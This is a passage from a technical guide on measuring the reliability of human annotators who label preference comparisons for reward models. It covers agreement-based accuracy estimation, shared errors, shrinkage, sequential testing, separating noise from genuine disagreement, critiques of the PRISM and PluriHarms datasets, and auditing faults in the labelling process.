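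Comparing an annotator with one other person is generally not enough to estimate the accuracy of either. Noah and Otto, from the earlier example, agree on 62 percent of comparisons, so their values of 2p − 1 multiply to 0.24. Accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 fit, but so do 0.9 and 0.65, or 0.98 and 0.625. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) shows that adding annotators who click at random doesn't help. Everyone agrees with a random clicker half the time, whatever their own accuracy.

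Hanada and Futami estimate accuracy with only two annotators by splitting the items into two groups in which the true answers occur in different proportions. A company could split its comparisons by whether its current reward model scores the left-hand or the right-hand response higher. Suppose the left-hand response is truly better in 75 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second. Noah then answers "left" 65 percent of the time in the first group and 35 percent in the second, a change of 30 points. Otto's share changes from 60 to 40 percent, or 20 points. Each change is proportional to that annotator's 2p − 1, so Otto's value is two thirds of Noah's. Since the two values multiply to 0.24, Noah's is √(0.24 / (2/3)) = 0.6, and his accuracy is 0.8. The company can calculate this without knowing the 75 and 25 percent figures.

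The method becomes unstable when the two groups have similar proportions. It also assumes that Noah's error rates are the same in both groups, which is doubtful for preferences because a comparison that misleads the reward model may mislead people too. The data can't show whether this assumption fails. In the general version, which has two error rates per annotator, the six observed frequencies are just enough to estimate the six unknowns, so none are left to test the assumption.

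### Three annotators and the mirror solution

If K annotators label the same items A or B, they can produce 2^K patterns of labels. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so the team observes 2^K − 1 independent numbers. If each item has a true answer, the unknowns are two error rates per annotator and the share of items whose true answer is A.

| Annotators | Independent frequencies observed | Unknowns |
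|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Matching counts don't guarantee a solution, but Hanada and Futami prove that three annotators suffice under certain assumptions. Agreement rates were enough for Maya, Noah and Otto because each had a single accuracy. Separate error rates for A and B also require the pattern across all three people. Let C₁₂ be the covariance of two annotators' labels, which measures how far they vary together, and let T be the equivalent for all three. If d is the share of items whose true answer is A, then:

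T² / (C₁₂ × C₁₃ × C₂₃) = (1 − 2d)² / (d × (1 − d))

The annotators' error rates cancel out of the left-hand side, so the team can solve for d first and then for the error rates. But the right-hand side is 0.76 both when d = 0.3 and when d = 0.7.

These two values belong to mirror-image solutions. Any solution can be turned into its mirror image by swapping the true labels A and B and replacing each annotator's accuracy with their error rate. Both solutions predict the same labels with the same probabilities, which is why accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 also fitted the agreement rates of Maya, Noah and Otto.

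The team has to choose between the two solutions on other grounds. Hanada and Futami only need to know that one particular annotator does better than chance, which a few reference questions could establish. Bonald and Combes instead assume that 2p − 1 is positive on average across the pool, and they show that the choice is hard when this average is barely above zero. In their worst case, two annotators are usually right, two are wrong just as often, and everyone else does only slightly better than chance. The labels show that the two pairs disagree, but only the others' slight tendency to be right indicates which pair is usually right.

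Hanada and Futami need two assumptions that they call strong, in addition to this choice and the three annotators who differ from chance. Annotators must err independently once the true answer is fixed, and each annotator's error rates must be the same for all items with the same true answer. The second assumption rarely holds for preferences because near ties are hard for everyone.

Suppose everyone is right on the easy half of the comparisons and guesses on the other half, so each person's accuracy is 75 percent. Any two annotators then agree on all of the easy half and on about half of the rest, or 75 percent of comparisons overall. Under the one-coin model, that agreement rate implies 2p − 1 = √0.5 ≈ 0.71, an accuracy of about 85 percent. Differences in difficulty make everyone look more reliable than they are. Crowd-BT and BBQ reduce this error by including the reward difference.

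The estimates can still be useful when the assumptions are in doubt. Hanada and Futami tested their method on photographs that three people had each labelled. When they adjusted a classifier's probabilities to match the annotators' average labels, it scored better against those labels but worse against the reference labels. Correcting for the estimated error rates reversed both changes. This was a pilot on one dataset, with the simple question of whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle.

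### Shared errors

Annotators may also make the same mistakes because they share a habit, which the interface or working conditions can encourage. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are each right 70 percent of the time. Ana errs independently, but Ben and Cleo both favour longer responses and agree with each other on 95 percent of comparisons. Ana agrees with each of them on 58 percent. The value of 2a − 1 is 0.9 for Ben and Cleo and 0.16 for the other two pairs, so the three-annotator calculation gives:

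Ben: (2p − 1)² = 0.9 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.9

Ana: (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.9 = 0.028

Ben and Cleo now appear to be right 97 percent of the time, and Ana 58 percent. These figures are wrong, and collecting more labels would make them more precise without correcting them.

A fourth annotator can expose the problem. Suppose Dev is also right 70 percent of the time and errs independently. Ben's estimated accuracy is 70 percent using Ana, Ben and Dev, but 97 percent using Ana, Ben and Cleo. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses such contradictions to test whether errors are independent. In its experiments with four classifiers, estimates from different trios were consistent when error correlations were small and inconsistent when they were large. The test can miss a habit that all four annotators share, because if they agreed with one another 95 percent of the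 time, every trio would yield an estimated accuracy of 97 percent.

High agreement therefore can't prove high accuracy, although low agreement can rule it out. *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) proves that if annotators tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement. This is because two annotators agree whenever both are right, and if they tend to be right on the same items, both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. The average agreement includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which has little effect with 200 annotators. In the running example, agreement of 73 percent limits average accuracy to about 86 percent. Average accuracy could still be 50 percent if the shared bias were strong enough.

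Asking more people to review the same label may not help either, because they may share a bias. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) models the chance that a reviewer supports a label as σ(w + Δ) if the label is correct and σ(−w + Δ) if it is wrong. The term w is the reviewer's ability to tell the difference, and Δ is the effect of a bias that all the reviewers share. If w = 1 and a bias toward longer responses makes Δ = 2, reviewers support a wrong label that favours the longer response 73 percent of the time, as often as unbiased reviewers with the same ability support a correct label.

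Starting from even odds, a team that ignores the bias will be 95 percent sure of the label after three supportive reviews, while a team that allows a 50 percent chance of bias will be 75 percent sure. If 73 percent of further reviews are supportive, the team cannot tell a correct label with unbiased reviewers from a wrong label with biased ones, however many reviews it collects. Yang and colleagues suggest getting a new label or sending the case to an arbitrator, who may be less exposed to the bias. When shared bias made reviews unreliable, their method modestly reduced the expected cost of errors and checks, by an average of 4.65 percent compared with tracking bias and correctness separately, but it requires a considerably more complicated model.

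When estimating annotator reliability, a team can treat annotators who tend to make the same mistakes as one source. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models that group annotators by the correlations between their labels, combine the labels within each group, and treat the groups as independent annotators. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this approach was more accurate than ordinary Dawid-Skene. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (2023) weights annotators so that a group with identical labelling patterns has the same total influence whatever its size. But accurate annotators also label alike, because they mostly give the right answer. So before reducing a group's weight, a team should check whether its members make the same mistakes on reference questions.

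### Sampling error and false flags

Reference questions avoid these ambiguities because the team already knows the answers, but 15 questions can't give a precise estimate. If an annotator with true accuracy p answers n independent questions, the standard error of their score is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95 percent of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For an accuracy of 0.85, the margins are:

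15 questions: 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 15) = 0.18

100 questions: 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.07

Suppose the company flags anyone who gets 10 or fewer of the 15 questions right. The probability of exactly x correct answers is:

P(x) = C(15, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ˣ

Here C(15, x) is the number of ways to choose which x answers are correct. For p = 0.85, the probabilities from x = 0 to x = 10 add up to 0.062. If all 200 annotators had this accuracy, the company would flag about 12 of them by chance. For p = 0.65, the probabilities from x = 11 to x = 15 add up to 0.35, so the rule passes about 35 percent of these weaker annotators. A stricter pass mark of 12 would pass only 17 percent of them but flag about 35 of the 200 good annotators.

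The probability that a flagged annotator is weak also depends on how many weak annotators there are. If 20 of the 200 annotators have an accuracy of 0.65 and the rest have 0.85, the original rule flags about 13 weak annotators and 11 good ones. If only 5 are weak, it flags about 3 weak annotators and 12 good ones.

With 100 reference questions and a rule that flags scores of 75 or lower, the company would flag about one good annotator in a pool of 200 and pass about 1 percent of weak ones. But the questions would add a third to each annotator's workload of 300 comparisons.

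Estimating accuracy from peer agreement may give the same precision for less money, because each annotator shares 300 comparisons with two other people. If everyone is right 84 percent of the time and errs independently, the estimate has a margin of about 0.06. That margin covers only sampling error. With enough labels, Ben would get a narrow interval around 97 percent, even though his true accuracy is 70 percent.

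### Beta-binomial shrinkage

An annotator who gets 10 of 15 questions right has a raw score of 67 percent. If most of the pool is much better than that, bad luck probably explains part of the low score. The beta-binomial model makes this adjustment by assuming that true accuracies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Let m be the average accuracy, and let k describe how closely the annotators cluster around it. After x correct answers to n questions, the estimate is:

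(k × m + x) / (k + n)

The number k plays the same role as the number of imaginary labels in BBQ. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Crowdsourcing Settings* (2017) describes an earlier method for choosing workers that starts from the same kind of distribution.

The company can estimate k from the spread of the scores. Suppose the 200 scores average 0.85 and have a variance of 0.013. Luck on 15 questions accounts for about 0.008 of this, which leaves 0.005 for real differences between annotators. The variance of the beta distribution is m(1 − m)/(k + 1), so with m = 0.85, k is about 25.

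The annotator with 10 correct answers out of 15 then gets an estimate of (25 × 0.85 + 10) / 40 = 0.78, with a 95 percent interval from 0.64 to 0.89. The chance that their true accuracy is below 0.70 is about 11 percent. Someone with 67 correct answers out of 100 has almost the same raw score but gets an estimate of 0.71, because the 100 real questions count for more than the 25 imaginary ones.

Shrinkage matters most when annotators have different numbers of labels. Without it, people with few labels tend to fill the top and bottom of a ranking. RGPO, a training method that scores annotators, gave its lowest scores mainly to such people. When everyone answers 15 questions, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged, so the company would flag the same people but have a better idea of how uncertain each flag is.

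A single beta curve also fits a pool poorly if some annotators click at random. It would raise the reliability estimate for an annotator who scored 7 out of 15 to 0.71, although random clicking explains that score better. A model with separate types of annotator, such as Cai and Li's mixture of attentive and random users, suits that pool better.

### Sequential testing

A fixed test gives everyone the same number of questions, even when the result is clear early. The statistician Abraham Wald developed an alternative in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. After each answer, the team updates how much more probable the answers so far would be from a weak annotator than from a good one.

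Suppose a weak annotator has an accuracy of 0.65 and a good one 0.85. The likelihood ratio of weak to good starts at 1. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.85 = 0.76, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.35/0.15 = 2.33. For error rates of about 5 percent in both directions, the company flags the annotator when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and passes them when it falls to 1/19. It would therefore flag an annotator whose first four answers are wrong and pass one whose first eleven are correct.

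This test needs about 26 questions on average for a good annotator and 22 for a weak one, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 47. An annotator in between, with an accuracy of 0.75, takes longer to test, at about 37 questions on average, and is about equally likely to be rated good or weak.

Sequential testing also prevents false flags from building up when a team checks repeatedly. Suppose the company gives everyone 15 new reference questions each week for six weeks and flags anyone who gets 10 or fewer right in any week. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.85 has a 0.938 chance of avoiding a flag each week, so the chance of at least one flag in six weeks is 1 − 0.938⁶, or 32 percent. The company would flag about 64 of 200 such annotators. Wald's limits allow for a check after every answer and keep the overall rate of false flags near 5 percent. That would still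 be about 10 of the 200, which is a good reason to look at an annotator's work before acting on a flag.

### Reporting an estimate

A team should report every reliability estimate with its interval, the number of labels behind it and the sense of reliability it measures. For one annotator in the running example, with 30 repeated comparisons added, the report might look like this:

| Sense of reliability | Estimate | 95% interval | Labels |
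|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy, raw | 0.67 | 0.42 to 0.85 | 15 reference questions |
| Reference accuracy, after shrinkage | 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.89 | The same 15, plus the pool's scores |
| Peer agreement | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 300 comparisons, each with two peers |
| Self-consistency | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.90 | 30 repeated comparisons |

The intervals for raw reference accuracy and self-consistency use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simple margin in small samples and never gives a limit above 1. The label count should reflect independent items, so comparisons from a single ranking should not each count as a full label. When the team reports a rationality parameter, β, it should also report the average β from the same fit. For any accuracy calculated from peer agreement, the team should also report whether different trios of annotators, or of groups, gave the same result,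 since the interval doesn't cover shared errors.

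## Telling unreliable work from honest disagreement

An annotator's agreement with peers can be low because they click carelessly or because they hold a minority view after careful judgment, and collecting more labels won't show which is the cause.

### Why a low score seems to mean poor work

The usual inference from frequent disagreement to poor work assumes that each comparison has one right answer, that all annotators are answering the same question, and that any departure from the right answer is an error. The Dawid-Skene model relies on these assumptions, which are reasonable for the patient records it was built for but harder to defend for preferences between chatbot responses.

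Suppose ten annotators label the same 300 comparisons. Thirty of these concern medication, and each pairs a cautious response that recommends seeing a doctor with one that answers directly. Seven annotators always prefer the cautious response, and three always prefer the direct one. On the other 270 comparisons, each annotator is right 85 percent of the time.

A model that assumes one right answer will treat the majority's choice on medication as correct. It will estimate the accuracy of the three annotators in the minority as near zero on that topic, although they would give the same labels if asked again. If the model estimates a single accuracy per person across all topics, the three score 76.5 percent and the seven in the majority score 86.5 percent. A pass mark of 80 percent would then flag only the three with the minority view.

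The medication labels fit the majority's view no better than the opposite solution, in which the direct response is always right and the seven annotators who prefer the cautious one are always wrong. The model rules out that solution because it assumes that most annotators do better than chance, so the "right answer" here is the one most annotators chose. If the vendor had happened to recruit seven people who like direct answers, the company would have flagged the annotators who prefer cautious ones.

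The error can carry over into the rewards. When annotators split 7–3 in favor of the cautious response, a plain Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than the direct response, which correctly predicts that it wins 70 percent of the time. If a team fits Crowd-BT to the medication comparisons alone, it may estimate a quality η near zero for the three annotators who chose the direct response. The model then counts their votes as votes for the cautious response, so a preference that three people in ten reject looks unanimous.

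### Testing the premises

Some comparisons have one right answer, such as those between a correct and an incorrect account of the rules of geocaching. In others, neither response is better. *Amulet* (2025), a study of language models as judges, found pairs in existing preference data as close as "You're welcome!" and "My pleasure!", where a forced choice depends on chance. It recommends a third label, "tie". In still other comparisons, each person prefers one response, but people disagree about which. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, looked at groups of people who had asked chatbots essentially the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when the context of the conversation was the same.

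The premise that everyone answers the same question can fail even when annotators are careful. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. The researchers slipped in pairs of identical responses, which received the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgements. Annotators were also highly stable when they rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Yet agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Inattention is a poor explanation for that difference, but the annotators may have had different ideas of what it takes for two texts to mean the same thing.

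Repeating items doesn't reveal whether annotators interpret the criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing for differential item functioning. In that test, a researcher compares two groups of annotators who answer most items alike and looks for items on which the groups differ.

If the last premise were true and departures from the average were only random error, an annotator's past departures would not help predict their next label. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 annotators to rate the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. The instructions gave an example for each end of the scale and told annotators to place everything else according to their own values. The researchers then had language models predict each annotator's ratings on 50 of the prompts. GPT-4.1 was off by about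 25 points on average when it had seen the mean ratings of the other 100 prompts, and by about 20 when it had seen that annotator's own ratings of them.

So the departures follow a pattern, but the pattern does not necessarily reflect different values. An annotator who rates everything 15 points higher than their peers is also predictable, and may only be using the scale differently. Demographic and psychological traits were much weaker predictors. Annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings and more educated annotators gave lower ones, but traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent when interactions between traits were included. A company that wants to know whether an annotator has a distinct point of view will learn more from their other labels than from their demographic profile.

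### Disagreement between people and within one person

The formula that Saravanan and colleagues use to separate passing noise from lasting differences can be derived in a few steps. Let a choice of response A score +1 and a choice of B score −1. Let m be one person's average score if they could answer the same comparison many times afresh. Then m is 1 for someone who always picks A, −1 for someone who always picks B and 0 for someone who tosses a coin. Let μ be the average of m over all annotators.

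Multiply two labels together and the product is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, so the probability of disagreement is (1 − average product) / 2. For two people drawn at random, the average product is μ². For one person answering twice, it is the average of m². This gives:

Disagreement between two people = (1 − μ²) / 2

Disagreement of one person with themselves = (1 − average of m²) / 2

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of (average of m² − μ²), and that quantity is the variance of m across annotators. Saravanan and colleagues write it as τ (the Greek letter tau) and call it persistent disagreement:

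Disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ / 2

Here are the values for several populations:

| Annotators | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Two equal camps, each picking its own side 80 percent of the time | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 70 percent always cautious, 30 percent always direct | 0.42 | 0 | 0.84 |
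| All pick the cautious response 70 percent of the time | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |

As with the even splits, only repeats tell apart the two populations in which the cautious response wins 70 percent of the time. (The figures assume a large pool. In a group of exactly ten with five on each side, two different members disagree 56 percent of the time, because nobody can be paired with themselves.)

Some annotators may have no preference and choose only because the interface makes them. Repeated labels can't distinguish them from annotators with a real but wavering view, because both groups' labels disagree half the time. Saravanan and colleagues calculate that when labels are anonymous and the choice is forced, a 70–30 split is consistent with any τ from 0 to 0.84 and with up to 60 percent of the answers coming from people with no preference. A "no preference" button would measure that share directly,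 but it wouldn't show whether people pressed it because the responses were equally good, they couldn't compare them, or they didn't want to answer.

Researchers simulated comparisons that each called for one of three actions: averaging out noise, personalising the model, or asking annotators more. Using only anonymous forced choices, they identified the right action about as often as chance. Adding repeats revealed lasting disagreement but not missing preferences, while adding a "no preference" option revealed only the latter. They could reliably identify all three cases only by using both.

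### The data a pipeline has to collect

To tell noise from disagreement, a company needs to have several annotators label the same items, give each annotator some items twice, attach a code to each label that identifies who gave it, and let annotators answer "no preference".

The company will also have to pool comparisons, because three labels per comparison are too few to estimate τ for any single one. Pooling works because the formula holds for averages as well as for individual comparisons. If each of the 200 annotators repeats 30 comparisons and a tenth of these concern medication, the company has 600 repeated pairs on that topic. A self-disagreement rate of 20 percent would then have a margin of error of about 3 points, if the repeats are independent.

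The company should calculate disagreement between people by counting how many pairs of different annotators disagree. Estimating μ for each comparison and squaring it instead underestimates τ by (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of labels. If annotators are evenly split and three of them label the comparison, the error is one third on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second showing must also be comparable to the first. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later scored 250 texts again. Their second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. With results like these, the formula could give a negative τ, which is impossible for a variance. Something had probably changed for both annotators between the rounds; perhaps they understood the task better. If the instructions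 changed between showings, the differences in scores would mix the effect of the new instructions with the annotators' own inconsistency.

Persistent disagreement can also come from habits, such as always clicking left or always picking the longer response, rather than from an honest difference of opinion. The company still needs swapped repeats and reference questions to catch these habits. Someone who passes both tests, repeats their own labels and disagrees with their peers on only one topic looks much more like the three annotators who wanted direct answers about medication. The company could ask that person for their reasons, which might show that they hold a different view or have misread the instructions.

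### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much of what annotators record isn't a preference. They cite decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same question at different times often had little relation. Ghafouri's team looked for similar behaviour in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

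For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. To get contested material, they asked participants to hold some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the numerical score. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses at each turn. Participants had no guidelines on what makes a response good, so PRISM has no right answers to check their ratings against.

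Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. The results depend heavily on which pairs they counted:

| Pairs counted | Number of pairs | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, main analysis | 683 | 136 (19.9 percent) |
| PRISM, appendix, at the same similarity threshold | 43,933 | 24,138 (54.9 percent) |
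| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7 percent) |

The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of their pairs. This figure appears beside the 683 pairs but matches the larger set, whose contents the paper doesn't explain. The larger set may include different models' responses to the same opening message, since 8,011 conversations with four responses each would produce about 48,000 such pairs. People should score those responses differently, because the purpose of the exercise was to compare them. The 56.4 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the typical annotator contradicts themselves.

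Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis, 71 had different responses and another 21 had responses from different models. The remaining 44 had the same prompt, response and model, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers read these 44 cases and sorted them into four groups:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | An accurate answer about geocaching, scored 89 and 15 |
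| Constructed preference: a judgement made on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: a misread response or misunderstood task | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They see this link between content and classification as support for their categories. But they had classified a case as a non-attitude partly because its content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so the link was largely built in. They also studied only the 44 inconsistent cases, and calculating a self-consistency rate would require knowing how many identical repeats received similar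 scores.

The 44 probably don't show people changing their minds over time either. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model side by side, and for a short message these could easily be identical. Several of the prompts are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", which few people would type twice. Some participants may have seen two identical responses and moved the sliders apart because they thought the task required different scores. That would still be a fault in the data, but an auditor would look for its cause in the interface.

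The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of similar but not identical prompts, each pair rated by nearly all of the 100 annotators. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each original prompt, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two, so two similar prompts may differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps. Their average ratings were 28 and 51, a gap that careful annotators might well produce.

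Their closer analysis allows for this. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. On the other four, 7.9 percent went more than 15 points in the wrong direction. Together, these account for 78 of 673 observations, or 11.6 percent, which is about a third of the headline rate.

In the most striking case, one annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Their average ratings were 80 and 65, so many annotators saw some difference between them. One prompt was about "ignoring alarms" and the other about suppressing automatic shutdown. If the wording made the first sound more dangerous to most people, either it swayed their judgement or the two requests weren't equivalent. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that independent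 checks would help.

### Does inconsistency change the verdict on harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistent annotators judge harm more leniently, and that removing them would therefore change the results. They use a different measure for this claim, the inconsistency ratio. They sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculate the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. They divide this by the variance expected if the same number of ratings were drawn at random from all of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent, and a ratio near 1 counts as no better than random grouping.

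Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. If the two halves are equal in size, removing one of them moves the overall average by half that gap, or 6.6 points. The abstract instead describes the full 13.2 points as the shift that results from filtering out inconsistent annotators.

The paper also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. In the simulation behind this figure, described in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure appears to combine these two opposite filters,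 since the counts add up to 28, or 18.7 percent. Removing only the less consistent half changes 17 verdicts, or 11.3 percent.

A more basic problem is that the ratio doesn't use repeated items. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. Priya rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, while Sam rates them all 95. Sam's variance within the theme is zero, so he counts as perfectly consistent. Priya's is 1,000, and if her ratings vary as much elsewhere, her ratio is about 1, even though she might give the same ratings next week. The ratio penalises her for noticing that prompts on the same theme differ in harm, which Li and colleagues deliberately arranged.

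The limits of the rating scale could also explain why consistent annotators seem stricter. Ratings that average 50 can have a variance of up to 2,500, but ratings that average 90 can't exceed 900, because the scale ends at 100. High ratings therefore tend to have low variance, even if all annotators are equally consistent. Dividing by each person's own baseline corrects for some of this ceiling effect, but not all of it in themes full of severe prompts, where a person's ratings bunch near 100 more than in the rest of their work. The reported correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm rating may thus be partly an effect of the scale.

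The researchers also tried to predict the ratio from 14 traits, including age, education, politics and psychological factors. None was a significant predictor at the 5 percent level among the 97 annotators in the model. The ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators, which suggests that it depends mainly on the content. The researchers conclude that companies can't screen out inconsistent people by background, and that inconsistency isn't a stable individual trait. The data support the first conclusion, at least for this measure. To support the second, they would have to measure the same people twice.

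The evidence shows that some annotators give the same response very different scores when they rate it more than once, and that researchers can't measure how often this happens in a dataset without planned repeats. It doesn't establish that most annotators lack stable preferences, or that the inconsistent ones are too lenient. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. That would provide the repeat rate that PRISM and PluriHarms lack.

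### A single summary or a record of differences

Many researchers who fit reward models treat the latent preference as a statistical summary that is useful if it predicts choices, not as a hidden number in annotators' heads. Someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A in this sense, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. Averaging over many people cancels out passing moods and slips. A product also needs a default behaviour, and in the medication example a cautious default would suit seven people in ten. The PluriHarms data also give this view some support, because features of the prompts explained 27 percent of the variance in harm ratings, far more than the annotators' traits did.

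Others think the summary discards what they most want to know. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that differences between annotators' labels are often informative and that researchers shouldn't treat them all as noise around one true answer. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, train a model to predict each annotator's label separately, so that its output can show where annotators are split. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues let the developer choose a jury of annotators whose predicted judgements count. A developer using this method on the medication questions would have to decide openly how many seats to give to people who want direct answers.

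Results from PRISM show that a higher average rating can hide a worse outcome for some groups. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups of Americans choose one language model for everyone. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white participants tended to choose models that the population as a whole rated higher but that left non-white participants worse off. No model was the favourite of a majority, and the most popular one won only 45 percent of the time when people compared it with up to three others.

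Averaging labels works well when annotators waver, because a model that learns each person's labels separately will mostly learn noise. When annotators are firmly divided, the case for modeling them separately is stronger, because an average reward describes a compromise that perhaps nobody wants. Measuring τ shows which case applies, but it doesn't determine whether the product should follow the cautious majority or the direct minority. The company has to make that choice, and it can do so only if it has kept the individual labels, because an average doesn't show that there were two firm camps. If it keeps the labels, it can still calculate an average later.

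## Finding faults in the collection process

An auditor can use the individual labels to find faults in the instructions, the interface, the supplier's training or the work schedule. The auditor groups reliability estimates in several ways and checks which groups score low.

### Breaking the estimates down

For each label, the auditor needs the annotator's code, the topic, the time, the supplier, the version of the instructions and interface, and the position of each response on the screen. They calculate the same estimate, such as reference accuracy, for each annotator, topic, week, supplier and version, and then for combinations such as each supplier's accuracy on each topic.

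Combinations such as supplier and topic matter because groups of annotators often do different work. Suppose two suppliers' annotators are equally good, with 85 percent accuracy on easy topics and 65 percent on hard ones. If one supplier gets 80 percent easy work and the other 20 percent, their overall accuracies will be 81 and 69 percent.

Each split also leaves less data per group. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people's judgements of whether "they" is singular or plural. Local students were right 80.8 percent of the time and crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5 percent of the time, but the pilot was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Detecting a gap that size would take about 95 independent answers from each group. The researchers also had to disregard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers. When more than half of a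 group fails, the fault is probably in how the team recruited and vetted people.

Four topics, six weeks, two suppliers and two interface versions make 96 groups to compare. About five would look faulty at the 5 percent level by chance alone. The auditor should therefore test any pattern on new data before concluding that it reflects a fault.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Confirming check |
|---|---|---|
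| One annotator is low on every topic | Carelessness, or a misread scale | Read some of their labels, repeat clear comparisons and ask how they understood the task |
| Everyone is low on one topic | A faulty instruction, or wrong answers to the reference questions | Have experts check the answers, then test the old and new instructions on random halves of the pool |
| One supplier is low on every topic | Poor recruitment or training | Give both suppliers the same comparisons |
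| Estimates fall during a shift or over a month | Fatigue, or a gradual change in how people apply the criteria | Repeat early comparisons later, and randomise the order of the work |
| Estimates change with a new interface | A confusing layout | Assign the old and new versions at random |
| Annotators favour the first response shown | An order effect, or better responses more often in first place | Show the same pairs in reverse order |
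| Several accounts agree unusually often | One person with several accounts, copying, or use of the same language model | Compare their timestamps and their wrong answers |

An annotator who is low on only one topic may simply hold a minority view.

### A faulty instruction on medical questions

Suppose the company's mean reference accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.76. The work covers four equally common topics: coding, travel, history and medicine. Accuracy on the first three is still 0.82, but on medical questions it has fallen to 0.58 for every annotator:

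(0.82 + 0.82 + 0.82 + 0.58) / 4 = 0.76

A company that looked only at individual scores would see many more annotators fail. If each annotator answers 15 reference questions, four of them medical, a rule that flags scores of 10 or lower would now flag about 58 of the 200 annotators, up from about 23. None of the 58 is less reliable than the other annotators. If the company dismissed them, medical accuracy would stay at 0.58 because their replacements would read the same instructions.

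The breakdown by topic uses 800 medical answers, which give a margin of error of about 0.03. But if everyone saw the same four medical questions, one wrong answer in the company's key would be enough to lower medical accuracy to 0.66. The auditor should therefore look at the accuracy for each question and ask a doctor to check the key.

Suppose the key is right, and the fall began on the day the company told annotators to prefer whichever response recommends seeing a doctor. In three eighths of the medical comparisons, that response is actually the worse one. Annotators follow the new instruction as accurately as they followed the old one, so they are right 82 percent of the time where it points to the better response and 18 percent of the time where it doesn't:

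0.625 × 0.82 + 0.375 × 0.18 = 0.58

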